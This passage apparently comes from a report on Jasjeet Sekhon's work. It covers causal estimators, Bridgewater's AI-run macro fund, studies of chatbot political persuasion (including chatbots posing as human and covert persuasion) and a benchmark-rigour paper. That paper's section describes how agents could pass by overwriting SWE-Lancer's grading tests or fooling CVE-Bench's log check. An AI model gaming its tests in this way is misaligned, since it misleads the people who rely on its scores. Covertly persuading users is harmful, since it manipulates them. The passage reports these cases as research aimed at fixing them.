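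The method suited the Facebook data because most versions were combinations of the same images, titles and buttons, so no single version was likely to be far better than the rest. If one version is exceptional, shrinkage will underestimate it, and the researchers suggest shrinking outliers less or not at all. They report that the method became their default for experiments with many versions. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) includes a modified form of the estimator as one of its options.

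### Two ways to estimate what didn't happen

Economists often have data on a few regions over many years, known as panel data, and want to study an event that affected only one region. In a well-known example, researchers wanted to know how rich the Basque Country would have been without the terrorism that began there in the early 1970s. They had yearly income data for 17 Spanish regions.

There are two common ways to fill in the missing figure. A time-series, or "horizontal", regression estimates from the other regions how a later year relates to earlier years, then applies that pattern to the Basque Country. A cross-sectional, or "vertical", regression estimates from the earlier years how the Basque Country relates to the other regions, then applies that relationship to the later year. The popular synthetic control method is vertical. Economists generally regarded the two approaches as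 fundamentally different.

*Same Root Different Leaves* (2022), by Shen, Ding, Sekhon and Bin Yu, proves that time series and cross-sectional methods often give exactly the same estimate. *Econometrica* published the paper in 2023. In a made-up example that shows why, one comparison region's income rises from 100 to 110, and the Basque Country's starts at 120.

- Horizontal: incomes grew by a factor of 1.1, so the estimate is 120 × 1.1 = 132.
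- Vertical: the Basque Country was 1.2 times as rich, so the estimate is 110 × 1.2 = 132.

Both are 120 × 110 ÷ 100. With many regions and years, the equivalent formula is b × A⁺ × c, where b is the Basque record before the event, A is the table of the other regions' earlier incomes, and c is their incomes in the later year. Multiplying by A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, corresponds to dividing by 100.

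The two estimates match for ordinary least squares (taking the smallest coefficients when several solutions fit equally well), ridge regression (which penalises large coefficients) and principal component regression (which first compresses the data into a few main patterns). This requires both regressions to use the same settings and to omit the intercept, a constant added to every prediction.

The horizontal and vertical estimates differ under the lasso and under the original synthetic control method, whose weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The example has only one weight, so it would have to be 1. The horizontal estimate would then be 120, the last Basque figure, and the vertical estimate would be 110, the other region's figure.

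Even when the two estimates are the same, their margins of error usually differ. The horizontal margin depends on how closely the other regions followed a common pattern in the later year, while the vertical margin depends on how steady the Basque Country's relationship to the other regions was before the terrorism. The intervals also have different targets, because the horizontal one averages over chance events in the other regions and the vertical one averages over chance events in the Basque Country's past.

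Shen and colleagues simulated 500 datasets based on each of three well-known studies, including one on a Californian anti-smoking law and one on German reunification. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained each target.

| Study | Horizontal interval, own target | Horizontal interval, vertical target | Vertical interval, own target | Vertical interval, horizontal target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
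| Basque Country | 92% | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| California | 95% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| West Germany | 94% | 100% | 94% | 49% |

Each interval works well for its own target but can be very inaccurate for the other. In the German case, a researcher who used the vertical interval for the horizontal target would miss it about half the time. A third interval, which accounts for both sources of randomness, contained its own target 94% or 95% of the time in all three studies.

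Researchers therefore have to decide where the randomness in their data comes from. Shen and colleagues suggest that in the Basque case it may be easier to imagine the terrorism starting in another year than in another region. Their intervals also assume that errors are independent across regions and years. Economic shocks often last several years, so the intervals may be less reliable on real data than in simulations.

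### Which companies use these methods

Bridgewater states that Sekhon's methods have been built into "machine learning platforms at Amazon, Google, Microsoft, and Netflix, among others", but doesn't name the methods or the platforms.

The claim about Amazon is well supported. In November 2021, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched CloudWatch Evidently, a service for testing new features on some of a website's users (*Introducing Amazon CloudWatch Evidently for feature experimentation and safer launches*, 2021). Customers could check the results at any time. AWS's *How Evidently calculates results* cites the 2021 confidence-sequence paper by Howard, Sekhon and their colleagues as further reading on the service's sequential testing, but doesn't give the formula Evidently used. Evidently was mainly a tool for running experiments, not a machine-learning platform. AWS scheduled support to end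 on 16 October 2025.

The claim about Netflix is unconfirmed, and the claims about Google and Microsoft are unchecked. They may well be true, since any company can use the free software for confidence sequences and the X-learner.

Evidence also comes from companies that Bridgewater doesn't name. Facebook's use of shrinkage is the clearest case, although the source is the paper that Sekhon wrote with Facebook researchers. In *Statistical methodology for frequentist experiments*, LaunchDarkly, which sells software for releasing and testing new features, credits its sequential tests to Howard's 2021 work and a later paper by Waudby-Smith and colleagues.

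Adobe uses confidence sequences too, but its *Confidence Sequences, p-values, and Confidence* credits the formula to Waudby-Smith and colleagues alone. The formula is algebraically the normal mixture above multiplied by the standard deviation estimated from the data. Statisticians were using mixtures of this kind decades before Sekhon worked on them, so Adobe's choice is weak evidence of his influence.

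## Work at Bridgewater Associates and the founding of AIA Labs, 2018 to 2026

While writing these papers, Sekhon worked at Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund firm in Westport, Connecticut. Ray Dalio started it in his New York apartment in 1975, and by mid-2026 it managed about $102 billion, according to Sen (2026) in *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*.

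### How a macro fund makes money

Bridgewater's flagship, Pure Alpha, is a macro fund, which bets on whole economies by trading stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities. Prices already reflect what most investors expect, so to make money, the fund has to be right about an economy when they are wrong.

Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, gave US inflation as an example in a podcast interview, published as Bridgewater's *Co-CIO Greg Jensen on AI, Our Outlook, and Optimistic Pricing* (2023). Investors expected inflation to return to the central bank's 2% target without much trouble, but Jensen thought 2% was more likely to be the floor than the ceiling.

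A fund can trade on a view like this with two kinds of government bond. If an ordinary ten-year bond yields 4% and an inflation-linked one yields 1.7% plus inflation, they pay the same when inflation averages 2.3%. A fund that expects 3% inflation buys the linked bond and sells the ordinary one. It can profit before the ten years are up, because the linked bond gains roughly 4% on the ordinary one as soon as other investors raise their inflation forecast by half a point.

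Bridgewater writes its views down as rules and has computers apply them. These programs, which apply knowledge that experts have spelled out, are called expert systems. Around the time Jensen joined in 1996, people with egg timers still applied the rules.

The rules can fail when conditions change. In the past, when interest rates rose quickly and stocks fell, households saved more, companies earned less and laid people off, and a recession followed. Jensen therefore expected the steep rate rises of 2022 to cause a downturn. But government payments during the pandemic had left households with a lot of cash, and they kept spending it. He later admitted that he should have seen this.

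### Trading analytics alongside two chairs

Sekhon joined Bridgewater in 2018 as head of machine learning, according to his company profile. His CV dates the job from 2019 and gives the title as head of advanced data science and machine learning. Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen and Jasjeet Sekhon Recognized as Top AI Experts*, from December 2023, gives 2016 as the year he joined, which is probably a mistake. He became chief scientist and head of AI and machine learning in 2023 and held that job until he left for DeepMind.

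Sekhon kept his university chairs, first at Berkeley and then at Yale, for about seven of his eight years at Bridgewater. He listed the firm under "Other Employment" on his December 2023 CV, possibly because he still considered the university his main job, though many academics lay out their CVs this way.

His early work there seems to have focused more on how to trade than on what to buy. Bridgewater's *Theo Saarinen* describes a team that Sekhon led between 2020 and 2023, which used machine learning to analyse trading. Jensen said in the podcast that the firm started with tasks like monitoring its transaction costs, because short-term trading produces far more data than the economy does.

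Estimating transaction costs is also a causal problem. A fund that buys $500 million of bonds pushes up their price. The true cost of the order depends on what the price would have been if the fund had stayed out of the market, which is a potential outcome nobody observes, like Jane's vote without the visit.

### Seventeen people and an artificial investor

Bridgewater had been working on AI since 2012, when it hired David Ferrucci. He had led the team behind Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson produced answers from data without reasoning about why they were right, and Ferrucci wanted to build a system that could reason. He stayed until 2021. Jensen also invested his own money in OpenAI's first funding round and was one of the first investors in Anthropic.

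In early 2023 Bridgewater set up AIA Labs, with Jensen in charge and Sekhon as chief scientist. A change of ownership helped pay for it. As control passed from Dalio to the board, the firm began keeping much more of its earnings, which Jensen said let it fund projects that wouldn't make money right away.

Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* describes the lab's goal as an artificial investor that does everything human investors do at least as well as the experts. By June 2023 the lab had 17 people. Jensen, who split his time, said the other 16 were "100% dedicated" to it. Sekhon still had his Yale chair, so this was not literally true of him unless he was on leave.

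Theo Saarinen, who studied for his PhD at Berkeley under Sekhon and Bin Yu, had a large part in the lab. He co-authored Sekhon's 2022 paper on linear trees. He advised Sekhon's trading team as a consultant from 2020, joined the lab full time in 2023 and became its chief research officer in 2026. Other staff came from AI companies, universities and investment firms.

### Theories from a language model, tests from statistics

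Jensen thinks a macro fund can't be run on statistics alone because there is too little history. Economic cycles last around seven years, so a century contains about 14 of them. Debt cycles can last 70 years, so a century may contain only one. More data points don't necessarily help. Jensen compared them to a record of every heartbeat for 49 years, which is no use when the heart attack comes.

His other example was Zillow, the property website, which used an AI model to find underpriced houses and then bought them. Its price data covered a huge number of houses but only a short part of the housing cycle. Zillow also tended to win an auction when the other bidders knew of a problem with the house that wasn't in Zillow's data. In Sekhon's terms, such problems were an unmeasured confounder that only showed up once the company started buying.

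LLMs have read about many more situations than any price series covers, but they make things up. Jensen called it "hopeless" to have one pick stocks by itself. The lab combines the two in a loop:

1. An LLM proposes theories about what moves a price.
2. Statistical models test whether each theory has held in the past, and where it has failed.
3. An LLM explains the results to a person or another AI agent, and brings up theories that contradict them.
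4. The objections lead to new tests.

In a made-up example, the LLM generates the theory that when a country's currency falls sharply, its central bank raises interest rates to defend it, which hurts short-term bonds. The statistical model shows that this held in 30 countries before 2000 but has hardly held since. The LLM then generates a new theory to test, that these countries now borrow more in their own currencies and have less reason to defend them.

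On the tests Bridgewater gives its trainees, GPT-3.5 did about as well as a first-year investment associate, and GPT-4 did significantly better. Jensen thought a firm could run the equivalent of millions of such associates at once if it could control the models' errors.

But scale also creates a statistical problem. If an LLM proposes 1,000 theories and none is true, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level. Sekhon had dealt with a similar problem in the Facebook experiments, where the message that performed best out of many had usually benefited from luck. Bridgewater describes its statistical models as "de-optimized", which presumably means that it stops them from fitting the past too closely. That should remove some of the false theories, though it is hard to judge how many without knowing the firm's rule.

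Jensen has also contradicted himself about what LLMs contribute. In 2023 he said they "pretty much understand the concept of greed", and that this was their big advantage over statistical models. A year later he told Bloomberg that LLMs don't know what greed or fear is, or what is likely to cause what (Basak, 2024, *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*). The loop can still work if the second view is right, but the statistical tests would have to reject many more bad ideas.

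The lab's historical data are one of its strengths. For each economic figure, Bridgewater records both the period it describes and the day it became known. Governments often revise growth figures months later, and a test that used the revised number would give the model information that no investor had at the time. LLMs have a similar problem that is harder to fix. Text from 2023 includes accounts of the 2008 crash, so if a model trained on that text "forecasts" the crash, the result is little evidence that it can predict crashes.

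At first the lab avoided teaching the system Bridgewater's own ideas, because Jensen didn't want it to reinvent the firm. This may have changed, since Bridgewater now lists feedback from its investors and its written reasoning about markets among the lab's main assets. The lab also uses models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company. The lab's technology chief, Aaron Linsky, has discussed the benefits of using several models in a talk with AWS.

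People still manage risk, acquire data and help carry out the trades, according to Basak. They also test the system by adding or removing a piece of information and seeing whether its conclusion changes. AIA Labs differs from the rest of the firm mainly in who writes the trading rules. In Pure Alpha, people write them with help from AI, while at AIA Labs people train a machine that works out the rules, as Institutional Investor (2026) explains.

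The lab is still some way from building a complete artificial investor. In June 2026 its researchers reported that even the simplest parts of an investor's job, such as filtering information, were surprisingly hard for LLMs, and that they had to train special models to do these tasks well.

### The AIA Macro fund

Bridgewater began testing the system in late 2023 with about $100 million of its Pure Alpha fund. On 1 July 2024 it opened a separate fund, now called AIA Macro, with money from more than half a dozen clients. Basak put the initial capital at almost $2 billion, while Bridgewater puts it at $1.6 billion "in nominal terms".

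By the end of 2025 the fund's size was $5 billion. In July 2026 Sen put it at about $4.5 billion, although the fund had made money in between, so either clients had withdrawn money or the two figures measure different things.

Nearly all the published returns come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The fund started 2025 slowly, according to InvestmentNews' *Bridgewater soars 26% to lead pack of biggest hedge funds*, but has done much better since. It returned an average of 13.2% a year from late 2023 to the end of September 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026).

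| Period | AIA Macro | Pure Alpha | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 6.5% | 26.4% | InvestmentNews |
| 2025, up to 29 December | 11.9% | 33% | Sen |
| Full year 2025 | 11% | 34% | Institutional Investor |
| January to June 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% | Sen |
| January to September 2026 | 16.4% | 18.4% | Hedgeweek |

The two figures for AIA Macro in 2025 don't quite match. The last trading days, fees or different versions of the fund could explain the difference.

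Pure Alpha takes more risk than AIA Macro, which accounts for a little of its lead in 2025. Pure Alpha's main version aims for annual volatility of about 18%, and AIA Macro's other name, AIA Labs 15, suggests a target of 15%. At 15% volatility, Pure Alpha's 34% return would have been about 28%, still far ahead. AIA Macro also trailed the average macro fund, which had gained 14.96% by the end of November, according to Goldman Sachs.

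The comparison looks better in 2026. Several famous macro funds had made little or nothing by the end of October, including Tudor's, up 1.5%, and Caxton's, down 3%, according to Institutional Investor's *Macro's Old Guard Is Running in Place*.

Less than three years of returns is too little to establish whether the system has skill. If the fund's annual volatility is about 15%, the standard error of its average annual return is about 9 percentage points (15 ÷ √2.8). If safe short-term bonds paid 4% a year over the same period, the fund beat them by about 9 points a year, or one standard error. It would have to maintain that margin for about 11 years to reach two standard errors.

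Pure Alpha's record shows that a few years of returns can be misleading. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), one version of the fund returned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, and then it had one of its best years ever.

The 13.2% average may also be slightly inflated because it includes the trial period. If the trial had gone badly, Bridgewater might never have opened the fund, and its returns would not be cited.

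### Did Sekhon generate the alpha?

When he left, Sekhon wrote that he had co-founded AIA Labs with Jensen and that it "generates alpha in global markets", CRN reported. Alpha is the return that general market movements don't explain. The published figures are total returns, so they can't confirm his claim. To check it, an outsider would need to know what the fund held, or at least how closely it moved with stocks and bonds.

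Sen (2026) reported that Sekhon "did not hold any investing responsibilities" at Bridgewater. This is consistent with his post crediting the alpha to the lab, since Jensen ran the fund and Sekhon was in charge of the science behind it. But it limits what readers can infer about him from the returns. He didn't decide how much risk to take or answer for the losses, and he can't take much credit for the timing of the trades. About half of the fund's 2026 gain came in the third quarter, months after he left.

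His claim to be a co-founder is fairly well supported. Bridgewater earlier described the lab as Jensen's project, but in June 2026, when Sekhon was on its board, it published a biography that credits both men. In December 2025, Sen had also named both as leaders of the AI team.

The Bridgewater years are good evidence that Sekhon could turn research into a commercial product with a colleague who had the authority to commit billions of dollars to it, but weaker evidence that he could run a business himself.

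### Markets as a test that AI can't max out

In the same post, Sekhon explained why he had wanted to build AI for markets. He called them "the ultimate game" because nobody can solve them and their benchmarks "cannot be saturated". A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to full marks, so it no longer distinguishes them. This happens quickly with fixed sets of questions, whose answers may also leak into the training data and let a model score well from memory.

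Markets have neither problem. Tomorrow's prices aren't in any training data, and there is no top score because a successful strategy uses up its own profits. Suppose a bond costs $100 and will be worth $110 next month. A program that predicts this will buy until the price is near $110, when almost no profit is left. If every investor gets a better AI, they all face tougher opponents. Before costs, alpha adds up to zero across all investors.

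The opponents in a market also look for weaknesses, and many are paid to find them. Jensen described a Go program that could easily beat professionals but lost to an amateur who had used a computer to search for a flaw. The program didn't detect that its opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a trick a child would have spotted.

Bridgewater goes further and describes markets as the first superintelligence that humans created, one that can't be hacked. This seems too strong. Traders have made money by placing fake orders to move prices, which is a kind of hacking. And if markets processed information better than anyone, Bridgewater couldn't expect to beat them, since its business depends on prices being slightly wrong some of the time.

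A bigger weakness is the noise in the score. It would take about 11 years to tell whether AIA Macro has any skill, and probably longer to tell which of two good systems is better, whereas a maths exam can show that in an afternoon. So although markets are a hard test to cheat on, they are a poor way to measure progress, at least for a fund that makes slow bets on economies. Forecasting many separate events gives quicker feedback, and the lab tried this with the AIA Forecaster, which it released in November 2025.

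Profits can also come from advantages other than intelligence, such as faster connections or better data. Bridgewater sells a fund based on the argument, so it has an interest in people accepting it.

### Public talks and notes on AI, 2024 and 2025

Sekhon began commenting publicly on the AI industry while at the lab. His October 2024 video talk on the state of AI and where it was going is on Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

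His most detailed piece came out on 31 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could reason in steps. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and reasoning tests. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, partly because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips.

In *What China's DeepSeek Means for AI*, Jensen and Sekhon disagreed, arguing that cheaper reasoning would lead people to buy more of it, so demand for computing power would probably grow faster. Their prediction held up well. A year later, Bridgewater projected that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

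Jensen and Sekhon also corrected the widely quoted $6 million cost of DeepSeek's model, which covered only the final training run. They put the total at $100 million or more, including data, salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. They thought even the $6 million was roughly what people in the industry would have expected by then. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already about ten times cheaper to use than the original GPT-4, a much weaker model released 15 months earlier.

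The note shows Sekhon's distrust of fixed benchmarks. Early tests suggested that R1's scores fell more than its rivals' when researchers slightly changed the questions. He and Jensen wrote that at most three AI labs in the world did not simply tune their models to the benchmarks, but they didn't name those labs.

The note was more pessimistic about companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which would struggle to make money from their models if a competitor could nearly match them within months. Yet Jensen and Sekhon also expected investors to keep funding the race to AGI, because the winner might take everything. These views are compatible, but they leave open whether the leading labs would turn out to be good businesses. The note disclosed that Jensen was an investor in Anthropic.

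They expected the real bubble to come later, after what they called the "Barnes & Noble moment". Amazon had threatened that bookseller's survival in the late 1990s, and they thought an AI-based competitor would eventually do the same to a big company outside the technology industry. Every other company would then feel it had to adopt AI.

The note is some of the best public evidence that Sekhon had thought about AI as a business, including costs, competition and who would profit. He wrote it with Jensen, so it's unclear which ideas were his. In November 2025, four months before Sekhon joined Google DeepMind, the two wrote another note, about what the company's Gemini 3 model meant for economies and markets.

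## Studies of chatbot persuasion and of AI agent benchmarks, 2025

In 2025, Sekhon co-wrote two papers, one on whether chatbots could sway voters and one on faulty tests of AI agents.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a campaign could persuade voters more cheaply with chatbots than with its usual adverts. The six authors, all at Yale, were Sekhon, four doctoral students, and Joshua Kalla, who had worked with Sekhon on doorstep experiments. They listed their names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

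### Receiving a message and accepting it

In a 1992 book, the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it, so

voters persuaded = people reached × share of them who change their minds

In a made-up example, a chatbot changes the minds of 100 of the 1,000 people who talk to it, or 10%. An advert that changes the mind of one viewer in 1,000 persuades ten times as many if a million people see it.

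Most earlier studies of AI persuasion measured only whether people accepted a message, because the researchers showed it to them directly. Chen and colleagues also objected that OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model relied mainly on raters' opinions of how persuasive a text seemed. Those opinions rarely match how much a text changes people's minds.

### Chatbots against videos

The first experiment ran in December 2024 with 5,198 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its subject was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups:

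- a video on an unrelated topic (the placebo)
- a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy
- a chatbot that argued for the policy and said it was an AI
- the same kind of chatbot posing as a human

The chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Sekhon's later employer, Anthropic. Their instructions came largely from training materials for human canvassers. The chatbots had to keep each reply under 60 words, ask for the participant's views, name the participant's emotions and answer common objections. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote about 100 words and the chatbot about 260.

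The researchers averaged answers to three questions about college costs for immigrants, each on a five-point scale. The table shows how much each treatment changed people's views compared with the placebo.

| | Chatbots | Human video |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.363 points | 0.349 points |
| Five weeks later | 0.206 points | 0.196 points |

The small differences between chatbots and video could easily be due to chance. Both effects shrank by a little over 40% in five weeks. About a third of participants skipped the follow-up survey, but the rate was similar in every group, so dropouts probably don't explain the result. Having the chatbot pose as a human made no detectable difference.

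The second experiment used campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds, because few campaigns can get voters to watch a three-minute video. It ran in March 2025 with 5,267 people, three issues and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the rise in the share of people who agreed with the side being argued, measured straight afterwards.

| Position argued | Chatbot | Advert |
|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 federal minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |
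| For lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| For transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the adverts were almost equally persuasive. On the full five-point scale, the adverts were ahead by 0.059 points (p = 0.018). The adverts took a minute or less, while a chatbot conversation could last more than eight minutes.

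### How the cost estimate works

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of each persuaded voter. They took the effect after five weeks to be 5 percentage points for both the chatbot and the video. (Their appendix gives about 7 points for the tuition question alone, and 5 is closer to the average of all three questions. Using 7 would lower every cost below by the same proportion.)

Campaign professionals put the price of adverts at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. But participants in the experiments had to watch the video and had been told to pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which cuts the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one viewer in 2,000. At 5 cents a view,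 that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

The researchers tried three ways of finding people for chatbots to talk to. They assumed the full effect of 5 percentage points would hold, so that one conversation in 20 would persuade someone.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta adverts offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
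| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The comparison depends almost entirely on treating the two methods differently. If f is the share of the survey effect that survives in real life, an advert costs $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × f), or $1 ÷ f, per persuaded voter. That is $100 if f is 1%, $50 if it is 2% and about $7 if it is 14%, the experts' median. At Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, the cost would fall to between $5 and $16 even if f were 1%.

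The assumption that chatbots keep their full effect looks too generous. Of the people who accepted the $1 offer on Meta, 59% wrote nothing to the chatbot. The $53 figure includes every conversation in which the person wrote at least one message. Requiring at least two messages raises it to about $73, and the typical participant in the experiments wrote four.

Chen and colleagues were open about these choices and called the calculation a bounding exercise. It makes sense as a worst case, since someone assessing a risk may want to assume that the new technology works well and the old one badly. But it is poor evidence that chatbots cost less than adverts, which may well be cheaper.

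"Persuaded voter" is also too strong a term. The experiments measured opinions about a policy, and a person can change their mind about tuition fees without changing their vote.

### Was reach the limit?

The paper's main conclusion was that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat to democracy than ordinary campaigning, because it was hard to get enough people to talk to them. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes.

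The Meta figures fit this conclusion less well. If half of all American adults saw the paid advert and responded like the first 8,253 who saw it, the chatbot would gain about 57,000 votes, more than the YouTube campaign. If the YouTube adverts kept 14% of their effect, they would gain more votes than the chatbot, 294,000, but they would also be far cheaper. So the paper's claims that chatbots might cost less and that adverts reach more people are hard to reconcile under the same assumptions.

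The response to the advert is better evidence for the reach problem. Fewer than one in 100 people who saw it wrote two or more messages, even with a dollar on offer.

### Chatbots pull ahead of human persuaders

The finding that chatbots were only as good as human persuaders was soon out of date. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on two large studies from December 2025, reported that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. In one of the studies, which was about candidates, Trump supporters who spent about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine.

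Three of the Yale researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), repeated the comparison with newer models, without Sekhon, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They found that chatbots were now more persuasive than campaign adverts, and attributed the change to better models. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the advert by 13.5.

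Their own earlier figures suggest that most of the new gap comes from weaker results for the adverts rather than stronger results for the chatbots. On the same immigration question, the chatbot's effect was also 20.3 points in the 2025 paper, but the advert's effect was higher then, at 19.1. On the minimum wage, the chatbots improved only slightly, from 12.5 to 13.6 points, while the estimate for the advert fell from 9.7 to 5.9 after an adjustment for differences between the two samples. The participants and conditions weren't identical, so this doesn't rule out progress in the models.

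Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported stronger evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

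In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The Yale chatbots had a similar limit of 60 words, which may partly explain why they only matched the videos. But the chatbots in the 2026 follow-up wrote more than twice as much in total and had the same effect on immigration views, so length can't be the whole explanation.

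### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Most of these effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign would therefore have to reach people close to election day or keep talking to them, and either approach makes reach more important. The researchers also noted that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes are hard to get outside a paid survey.

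One way round this problem is to put the persuasion into a chatbot that people already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

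| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

This is the best test so far of the Yale conclusion, which it mostly supports. The chatbot could change minds in the open conversation, so the hidden version presumably failed because the subject rarely came up or the arguments were too mild to notice. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument.

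Still, if a company did this to 100 million users, a 1-point effect would amount to a million people, at almost no cost per conversation. The true effect may not be that large, though. With three groups of about equal size, the standard error would be roughly 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's earlier answers, which is larger than the estimated effect.

Campaigns are also trying to extend their reach by experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described before the 2026 midterm elections. But in November, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. This doesn't establish that it fails there, because a secret campaign would be hard to spot and its effect on an election even harder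 to measure. For now, though, the claim about reach has held up much better than the claim that chatbots only match human persuaders.

### When an AI agent passes by doing nothing

In their note on DeepSeek, Sekhon and Jensen had complained that most AI labs tuned their models to the benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different weakness, benchmarks that give wrong scores even when nobody has tuned a model to them. Sekhon is 18th of the 25 authors, most of whom came from other universities, AI companies and research institutes. There is no public breakdown of their contributions, so the paper is weak evidence of his own ideas.

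An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a program or booking a flight. Its work is harder to grade than a multiple-choice exam because the result may be a changed database or a few hundred lines of code, and another program usually has to check whether it is correct.

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
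- Outcome validity: the test records a pass if and only if the agent really completed the task.

A driving test in an empty car park lacks task validity, because people who can't cope with traffic can pass it. If the examiner passes everyone who brings the car back undamaged, the test lacks outcome validity.

One of the faulty benchmarks was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The right response is to refuse, so an agent passes these tasks if the booking database stays the same. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, and it scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

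Testing an agent that does nothing works like the placebo tests that Sekhon had demanded in observational studies. Such an agent has no ability, so any score above zero is an error in the test. But 38 points is the largest error this flaw can cause, and an agent that reads the rules and refuses for the right reason should receive credit.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had a worse flaw. It stored its grading tests in a password-protected file on a system the agent could edit. The agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could replace them with tests that always pass, such as a check that 1 equals 1. An agent could therefore score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

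Benchmark errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a computer, and some of its tasks rely on live websites. By 2025, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section. This lowered the measured success rate of a leading agent by 28 points.

### What the checklist changed

Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and how developers report their results. Its items include clearing out old data before each task, preventing the agent from accessing the answers, and testing what score an agent gets by guessing. For flaws that developers can't fix, the checklist calls for an estimate of how much they distort the scores.

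They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Each item counts for one point, however serious the problem, so the total is a rough guide at best. For example, SWE-Lancer has a fatal flaw that violates only one item.

The clearest improvement was to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark checked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused. This flaw had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

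Trial runs also showed that agents kept passing a task that required tricking a website into contacting a forbidden server, because they could contact the server themselves. Blocking that shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues reported that the overestimate fell by 33 points overall, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the reduction.

Other researchers have since used the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science. It goes through the checklist's three parts and names the lack of a human comparison as the main gap. Its developers keep the data used for the final score from the agent and have a separate agent do the marking. Withholding data is harder in forecasting tests, where a web search can turn up articles written after the event.

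## The AIA Forecaster: an AI system that predicts events, November 2025

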